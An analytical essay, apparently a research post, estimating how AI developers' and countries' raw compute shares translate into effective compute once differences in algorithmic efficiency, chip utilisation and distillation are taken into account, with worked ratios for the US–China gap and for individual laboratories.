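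Only the product E × u has to match across companies, so a company with poor utilisation and very good data could have an accurate raw share by luck. Effective shares also stay the same when companies' multipliers differ but grow at the same rate. If Birch's multiplier starts at three times Alder's and both then improve at the same rate, Birch keeps its two-thirds share of effective compute indefinitely.

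Another way to write the formula is

effective share = raw share × (the holder's E × u ÷ the compute-weighted average of E × u)

A large holder makes up most of that average, so its own improvements barely change its share. If a holder with 90% of the chips doubles its multiplier, its share rises to 95%. If the holder with the other 10% doubles its multiplier instead, its share rises to 18%. The ratio between the two holders changes by a factor of two in both cases, so the calculations below mostly use ratios.

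If gains depend on scale, shared methods cancel only when the reference is a method that the holders still use.

### Published conversions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published one of the best-known conversions from raw to effective compute in 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

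Four years at that rate gives 10,000×, but Aschenbrenner forecast about 100,000× in the four years after GPT-4. His best guess for algorithms was about 100×, so hardware would have to supply nearly 1,000×. He considered that plausible but less certain than a 100× hardware gain. He counted gains from tools and from training on human feedback separately, so his effective compute covers only the base model.

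That forecast is for the frontier as a whole and doesn't estimate shares. But Situational Awareness also predicts that the secrets that laboratories were then developing would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If one laboratory had 10 times as much compute as its rival, a private 10× gain by the leader could widen the lead to 100:1, while the same gain by the rival could erase it.

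RAND, an American research institute, also warns that theft could save a rival years of work. It estimates that efficiency improves roughly 3× a year, so two years' worth of stolen methods could make a rival's compute about nine times as effective.

Some published rates already include hardware improvements. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model of given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or 4× a year, through better algorithms and chips combined. A stock measured in H100 equivalents already includes chip improvements, so using 4× as the growth of E would count them twice. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing 4 by 1.49 gives about 2.7× a year, close to the 2024 estimate for language models.

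The 2025 compute forecast from AI 2027 calculates shares in H100 equivalents, with no efficiency term. It assumes for illustration that OpenAI leads, and projects that OpenAI's share of world compute will rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

China's total share of C stays at around 13% in that forecast, but the part it devotes to frontier AI rises from about 2% of world compute to 12%, because China pools its chips into one effort. This raises China's u about sixfold. OpenAI's lead over the Chinese effort shrinks from 2.5:1 to 1.7:1, even though OpenAI's share quadruples.

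In the later article, AI Futures Project uses a similar forecast to estimate how far a Chinese project would lag behind the leading American one. The United States has five times China's compute in this forecast, but the leading American project has 15–20% of the world's compute and a pooled Chinese project has 10%, a ratio of only 1.5:1 to 2:1. The group forecasts that the Chinese project would be three to six months behind, assuming that algorithmic secrets leak too quickly for either country to get far ahead on methods.

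Those numbers are nearly consistent. In AI 2027, the leading company's compute grows 3.4× a year. If methods also improve 3× a year, effective compute grows about 10×, and a lead of 1.5:1 to 2:1 amounts to two to three and a half months. A six-month lag would require either a further American advantage of about 2× in methods or utilisation, or slower progress.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a 10× compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. It assumes that China has no efficiency edge, since most advances spread quickly or get stolen. If only training compute grew, at 5× a year, a 10× advantage would equal a 17-month lead, within that range. But the leader's methods also improve, so its effective compute grows tenfold sooner, in ten months if methods improve 3× a year and in seven if they improve 10× a year.

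The essay uses the comparison to argue that safety rules adding 1–2% to the cost of training would only reduce a 10× lead to about 9.8×. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, that difference is about three days of progress. The conclusion holds even though the essay's estimate of the lead in years is probably too long.

### When more chips produce better methods

All these conversions treat E and C as separate, but developers use chips to find better methods. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is smaller than the compute advantage because research can't be divided perfectly among more machines.

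Suppose the slower laboratory improves its methods 3× a year and the faster one makes 1.9 years of that progress each year, so its methods improve 3^1.9, or about 8×. If they start with equally good methods and share nothing, the faster laboratory's 3.5:1 lead in compute becomes a lead of more than 9:1 in effective compute after one year. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can acquire much of it by distilling models or by stealing weights and methods.

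*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has an equation for this process. With X for experimental compute,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If two companies share nothing and their experimental compute grows at the same rate, the ratio of their multipliers eventually settles at the ratio of their experimental compute raised to the power λ/β. If λ equals β, a 10:1 lead in chips would become a 10:1 lead in methods and so a 100:1 lead in effective compute. With perfect leakage, the lead in effective compute would stay at 10:1.

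Ho says followers with little compute might innovate faster because they can take more risks, since an untested method that fails in a small training run wastes fewer resources. But he expects richer laboratories to do at least as well, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, for example, came from Google and OpenAI.

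### A tenfold lead and older methods

Take the estimated 10:1 lead of the top American developers over the top Chinese ones, and assume equal usable fractions. If the follower's methods are L months behind and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the leader's multiplier is g^(L/12) times the follower's. The ratio of effective compute is then

10 × g^(L/12)

The table treats each group as a single holder. Its last column is the follower's share of their combined effective compute.

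| Follower's methods | Leader : follower | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the leader's | 10:1 | 9% |
| 4 months old, g = 3 | 14:1 | 6% |
| 4 months old, g = 10 | 22:1 | 4% |
| 9 months old, g = 3 | 23:1 | 4% |
| 9 months old, g = 10 | 56:1 | 2% |
| As good, and distillation triples effective compute | about 3:1 | 23% |

A follower can also use distillation while relying on old methods. If distillation triples its effective compute, a follower nine months behind at g = 10 faces a ratio of 19:1. With the same tripling, a follower four months behind at g = 3 faces less than 5:1, which is better than its raw share implies.

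The lags of four and nine months are assumptions that resemble recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail in capability, but nobody has measured how old Chinese methods are. The matched models of 2025 were consistent with no efficiency lag, or even with a DeepSeek lead.

### Reading a capability lag backwards

A measured lag, such as Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models, gives an independent estimate of the gap. If the leader's training compute grows 5× a year and its methods improve by a factor of g, its effective compute grows by 5 × g. Over seven months that makes

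(5 × g)^(7/12)

or about 5× for g = 3 and 10× for g = 10. This is the gap in effective compute between the best models, not between the stocks behind them. To compare it with the 10:1 ratio of stocks, one has to assume that both sides put the same fraction of their chips into their best model.

On that assumption, g = 10 is consistent with American and Chinese chips being equally productive and the whole lag coming from the difference in stocks. With g = 3, the Chinese developers got about twice as much effective compute from each chip as the Americans did. They could have done that through distillation, by using fewer chips to serve customers, or by concentrating on fewer models, but the calculation can't separate these explanations.

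More recent inputs give a similar picture. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven times the compute and six to nine months in models. A 7:1 gap in effective compute would take between eight and nine months to cross at g = 3 and six months at g = 10. Both fall within Wang's range, so these figures don't require either country to have better methods. (The compute figure is for whole countries, though, and the lag is between their leading laboratories.)

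The implied gap is very sensitive to the lag. At g = 3, it is 2.5× for Epoch AI's shortest lag (four months) and 24× for its longest (14 months). At g = 10, it is 3.7× and 96×. The gap also depends on how fast training compute grows, and the 5× trend may not describe the leading models, since some frontier Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the leading models' training compute had stopped growing, a seven-month lag would imply a gap of only 1.9× at g = 3 and 3.8× at g = 10.

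L in the earlier formula has to be the efficiency lag. The seven-month lag is a capability lag, so it already includes the effect of having fewer chips. Using it as L gives 19:1 for g = 3 and 38:1 for g = 10, but both are wrong because the formula also multiplies by the 10:1 stock ratio, which counts the shortage of chips twice. The result is about four times the gap found by working backwards from the same lag, whatever the value of g.

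### One better method and the concentration index

With several holders, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index can use effective shares instead of raw ones. If all holders have equal multipliers, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give an index of 0.46. If the leader's multiplier doubles, effective compute becomes 120, 30 and 10. Dividing by the total of 160 gives shares of 75%, 19% and 6%, and the index rises to 0.60.

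If the second holder's multiplier doubles instead, the products are 60, 60 and 10. The shares become 46%, 46% and 8%, and the index falls to 0.43.

Amodei's typical compute multipliers, which Josephson also quotes, range from frequent gains of about 1.2× to rare ones of 10×.

| Size of the private gain | Index if the leader has it | Index if the second holder has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 |
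| 1.2× | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2× | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 10× | 0.88 | 0.68 |

A small advantage for the second holder makes the field less concentrated because it brings the top two closer together. A 10× advantage gives the second holder 81% of the effective compute, which makes it the new leader and leaves the field more concentrated than before. The index doesn't show the change of leader, so anyone using it should also publish the shares.

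### Which input matters most

In the comparison between the US and China, the three inputs have very different ranges. The range for C below is the published interval around the 10:1 estimate. At the low end of the range for u, Chinese developers put as large a share of their research compute into final runs as MiniMax did, and American developers put in as small a share as OpenAI did. At the high end, only American developers train in 8 bits. The low figure for E comes from a threefold gain from distillation, and the high figure comes from a nine-month lag at g = 10.

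| Input | Leader's value ÷ follower's, low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock, C | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Usable fraction, u | 0.4 | 1.5 | about 3½ |
| Efficiency multiplier, E | 0.33 | 5.6 | 17 |

Using every low value puts the follower very slightly ahead, while using every high value gives the leader about 150 times as much effective compute as the follower. Neither result is likely, since the errors would all have to point the same way. Most of the uncertainty clearly comes from relative efficiency, so counting chips more accurately would help much less than learning how the developers' methods compare.

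The pace of software progress affects effective-compute shares only to the extent that developers keep their improvements private.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues offers a direct estimate of relative efficiency. In their sample of 61 large models from major developers, OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek in the equation is 0.29 and the slope on the logarithm of compute is 0.467. Converting the difference gives

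10^(0.29/0.467) ≈ 4.2

so OpenAI appears to use its compute about four times as efficiently. The same calculation gives Anthropic a 2.4× advantage over DeepSeek and puts Google almost level with it. On this evidence, a 10:1 lead in stocks could be anything from 10:1 to 42:1 in effective compute, depending on which American company one has in mind.

These estimates are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. If the errors in the two developers' effects are independent, one standard error on the OpenAI comparison is a factor of about seven, so the 4.2× could easily be 0.6× or 30×. Using major developers' models of every size lowers the estimate to 1.9×. The compute figures for large closed models are one website's estimates, and the main sample excludes reasoning models.

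The same regression ranks xAI as the most efficient of these developers, seven times as efficient as DeepSeek. That is hard to reconcile with Grok 3, which used almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1 to reach a similar score, although R1 is a reasoning model and is not in the sample.

The usable fraction is less uncertain than efficiency but can change much faster. Dean and Larsen give an example of a deliberate slowdown in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. If a company with a 10:1 lead in effective compute did this alone, and its training compute fell in proportion, its lead would drop to about 3:1. The company could restore the 10:1 lead by reassigning the same chips.

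## Is raw compute share a fair guide?

In theory, differences in method and allocation can make effective shares very different from raw ones. Raw share would still be a fair guide to capability provided that good methods spread quickly, any lasting advantage belonged to the holders with the most compute, and holders put similar fractions of their chips into AI development.

If methods spread immediately and the fractions match, efficiency cancels out and raw compute shares equal effective compute shares. If methods stay private but the biggest holders have the best ones, raw share still ranks holders correctly but understates the leader's advantage.

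### Good methods spread quickly

Efficiency gains have often spread across developers within a year or two. Several laboratories had reasoning models a few months after OpenAI's first one, and in data from Mertens and colleagues, developers shared a 7.5× efficiency gain in about 19 months.

The leading laboratories still behave as if their secrets were worth keeping. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which would be pointless if rivals were about to learn it all anyway. (Companies also have reasons to redact more than they need to.)

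Secret methods can give a leader an advantage even if they don't stay secret for long. If a leader's methods always reach everyone else after four months, and methods improve 3× a year, the leader's advantage stays at 1.4×. That is about the same as the gap in compute between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, and far smaller than the gap between the United States and China.

The same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when progress speeds up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that better methods must then have supplied all of the extra speed. Since methods are only one of the two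 factors in effective compute, they must have been improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If the old rate was 3× a year, compounding 2.5 times as fast gives about 16× a year. A four-month delay would then give the leader a 2.5× advantage, and a nine-month delay almost 8×, compared with 2.3× for nine months at the old rate.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1× to 2.9×, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4×. The drop could mean that Anthropic was increasing its lead over other companies, or only that those companies' earlier models make the old trend look faster.

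### The biggest holders make the lasting gains

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. This is the main reason Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that developers with little compute can out-innovate those with a lot. Compute also attracts researchers. Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get access to much more compute there.

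Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast implies that research speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. Tadepalli uses a more explicit model, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling R&D compute alone makes progress 37% faster, and doubling labour alone makes it 46% faster. With 3.5 times the compute and the same labour, progress is about 1.8 times as fast, close to Parrack's figure. But AI systems now do some of the labour, so more compute can also add labour. A laboratory with 3.5 times as much of both would progress 3.5 times as fast.

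Tadepalli applies this model to METR's report, which tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI made researchers K times as productive, they would have K times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them K times the R&D compute. Progress would then be K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and the extra compute would account for 45% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. AI's own share would fall from 80% to 0.55 × 80% = 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

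METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can run far more experiments without enlarging its main training runs. But Tadepalli infers the extra R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. If additional chips were scarce or very expensive, the company would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and, according to You, was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. This shows that it could buy a lot of compute, but not that its research compute grew faster in the past year than before, which it must have done to explain the acceleration.

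The amount of extra R&D compute also affects how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra uses a similar model with equal weights on labour and experiments. In this model, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10× because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×. If R&D compute had risen in step with labour, as Tadepalli assumes, two to three times the labour would have been enough at the start.

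A 10× uplift would be surprisingly large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4× uplift as help that the company would trade away only if its staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. Its author thought even that very unlikely at the time. METR's evidence is newer, but it relies on workers' own estimates of their productivity, which are a weak basis for choosing between 3× and 10×.

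Many important advances have needed little compute. One H100 running at half its peak could now train the smaller Transformer from the original 2017 paper in under two hours. Sanderson and colleagues observe that researchers may often discover a method in small experiments even when its largest benefits appear only at scale. They also cite an early 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek, which used 40% of the compute of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and performed about as well. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun find new techniques using eight chips.

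The cost of a successful run leaves out the failed runs and the larger runs that test whether an idea is worth scaling up. Ho concedes that inventing the Transformer and reasoning models may not have required much compute, but finds it telling that laboratories with a lot of compute invented them. Those laboratories' wealth and talent could explain this as well as their experiments could, so it is only moderate evidence that compute helps produce new ideas. DeepSeek has invented more than most companies despite having few chips, but its chief executive says its problem has been the bans on advanced chips, not money.

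Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against the most extreme view of experiment bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. The acceleration is still consistent with a more moderate view, that a shortage of compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

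More compute probably does bring better methods, but the link is loose. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a company with 50% more compute than its rival does research only about 22% faster, and one good idea from the rival can outweigh that. A tenfold advantage makes research about three times as fast, which is much harder to overcome.

The growing use of AI in research should strengthen the link between compute and capability. Ho expects frontier companies to run more copies of the best models on their own research than their competitors can, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. A developer with both the chips and the best model would benefit more than a company that only owned a lot of hardware.

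### Holders use similar fractions of their chips for AI development

This condition fails for owners such as Google, which rents out many of its chips and uses others for search, advertising and video. Counting chips by user removes most of that problem, but users also differ. For example, smaller Chinese developers and OpenAI have put quite different shares of their research budgets into final training runs.

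There is a reasonable argument that competition should bring the fractions closer together for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have similar businesses. Frontier developers all need to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model, and a company that badly neglected one of these would fall behind its competitors. The argument is much weaker for Meta or ByteDance, whose main products don't depend on having a frontier language model.

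A holder can also choose to change the fraction of its compute that it uses for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping this fraction at 15% for AI companies, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) by a year, even though the companies would keep all their chips. Raw share is therefore closer to a measure of what a holder could do than of what it is doing.

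Dean and Larsen want an independent auditor to verify the allocation figures that companies publish. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company. But one company's figures can't show whether allocation fractions match across the industry.

### How companies compare

Google is the clearest case in which raw compute share seems to be a poor guide to capability. At the end of 2025 it owned more than four times as much compute as Anthropic used, and its supply keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about two million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Yet Google trailed Anthropic and OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026.

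The puzzle of how Google DeepMind could fall behind almost disappears when compute is counted by who uses it rather than who owns it. In December 2025, DeepMind had about 1.3 times as much compute as Anthropic and slightly less than OpenAI, with wide error margins. It could fall behind from that position even if its rivals had no special advantage in method. Google's chips still matter for the future because Google could move some of them to DeepMind as its contracts with other customers end.

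xAI is a harder case for the idea that methods soon become common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as xAI's Grok 3 and scored higher with less than a tenth of the training compute. Ho thinks that both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The compute estimates could be wrong by several-fold, but an error large enough to make the two models equally efficient would be surprising.

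The comparison is weaker evidence against raw compute share than it looks. xAI would have ranked first by largest training run, but it had the smallest compute stock of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, and it didn't lead in capability. Its runs were large because of how it chose to use its chips. At 40% utilisation, xAI's December 2025 stock could have repeated the Grok 4 run in 24 days, and OpenAI's could have in under nine.

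xAI later rented out a whole data centre to Anthropic, which suggests one way that user shares might come to reflect efficiency. A developer whose models sell well can outbid others for chips. If the best methods bring in the most revenue, compute will tend to follow them, although investors can keep a less efficient developer supplied for years.

DeepSeek, a smaller holder of compute, got closer to the frontier than its compute would suggest. Its R1 model came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and scored about as well as o1, using what Epoch AI guesses was a tenth of the training compute. If effective compute at the frontier was growing 15× a year (5× from training compute and 3× from methods), a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should have been ten months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.5× in effective compute, so DeepSeek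 seems to have made up the remaining factor of about four.

Part of that factor may have come from OpenAI's own work, through hints about o1 and the model-written answers in DeepSeek's training data. OpenAI, the larger holder of compute, still got there first, and it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published in July 2026, calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. ByteDance is a far larger company, and Ho guesses that its Doubao Pro, like Grok, was inefficient for its size. ByteDance likely also had more compute for AI development, though no published count shows this. If it did, raw compute share would have wrongly ranked it above Moonshot.

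ByteDance may have needed its chips to recommend videos and serve a mass-market chatbot. Distillation is another possible explanation. American agencies have accused Moonshot of training K3 partly on Claude's outputs, and ByteDance was not among the six companies they named. Neither explanation requires Moonshot to have found better methods on its own. But someone who knew only the chip counts couldn't use either one to predict which company will have the better model.

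### Three ways raw share could mislead

Raw compute share could understate concentration if the leaders keep their best methods private, especially methods that work better at scale. Evidence of this would be a capability gap that widens while the compute ratio stays the same. Ho saw no such pattern in April 2026. The gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown somewhat, and the capability gap hadn't changed much. But Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, had suggested that the gap might be widening, and the acceleration at Anthropic came too late to affect Ho's data much. If other leading developers are accelerating too and followers aren't, the capability gap should be clearly wider within a year.

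Raw share could also overstate concentration, because followers can catch up with relatively little compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer list what Chinese developers may get from the United States: smuggled chips, American models' answers to train on (distillation), purchased training environments, knowledge from espionage and returning researchers, and help from American models with development. They focus most on distillation because its effect could be large and American companies could limit it. If these sources matter a lot, cutting them off should make Chinese models fall behind even if Chinese developers keep the same number of chips.

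The restrictions of autumn 2026 won't clearly separate the effect of chips from that of distillation, because the United States tightened access to chips and its laboratories tightened access to their models at almost the same time. A longer lag could come from either. Developers outside China that train open models would be more informative, because they have lost some opportunities for distillation but none of their chips. If they slow down too, distillation probably accounted for much of the earlier progress.

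The remaining possibility is that raw share ranks holders correctly but exaggerates the distance between them. Wang's 7:1 ratio gives the United States 88% of the two countries' compute, but Chinese models can do most of what American models could do only six to nine months earlier. Someone who saw only the 88% might think China had almost no advanced AI. A ranking that stayed the same for years while the lags remained short would support this view. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute took first place and held it, that would be strong evidence against it.

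This last view fits countries best in 2026. Ho reaches a similar conclusion about developers. He considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and thinks efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth as much of it, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would. The other two views describe real effects that partly offset each other, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

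### Which comparisons hold up

A gap in raw compute settles a ranking only if it is larger than the possible error from other factors. Among developers near the frontier, a threefold difference in methods and a twofold difference in allocation are both plausible. If both favoured the smaller holder, they would cancel a lead of 6:1. If the two are independent, a typical combined error is nearer 4:1. These figures are judgements, and the gap would need to be wider if the larger efficiency differences in Mertens and colleagues' regression are right.

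Counts of compute in use can't rank the leading American laboratories by this standard because their totals are too close. In December 2025, OpenAI, the largest of the five, had only 2.8 times as much compute as xAI, the smallest. If compute at the top two has grown in line with their spending, Anthropic went from 68% of OpenAI's total to almost 90% by November 2026, and better data or a few good ideas could easily outweigh the remaining gap.

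OpenAI's compute lead over DeepSeek, between 5:1 and 10:1, is near the limit, and the top American developers' lead over the top Chinese ones, about 10:1, is beyond it. The ranking of the two countries is therefore fairly safe, unless Chinese companies rent far more compute abroad than reporters have found. Country totals also combine many developers, so one company's unusually good or bad methods matter less.

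Raw share is also useful for following trends, because a steady bias affects every year's figure equally. If a developer's share of compute doubles in two years, its methods would have to become about half as efficient relative to everyone else's for its effective share to stay the same. A change that large is possible, but it would probably show up in the developer's models. The analyst has to count compute the same way each time, by owner or by user, and check what caused any sudden jump, such as Anthropic's lease of xAI's data centre.
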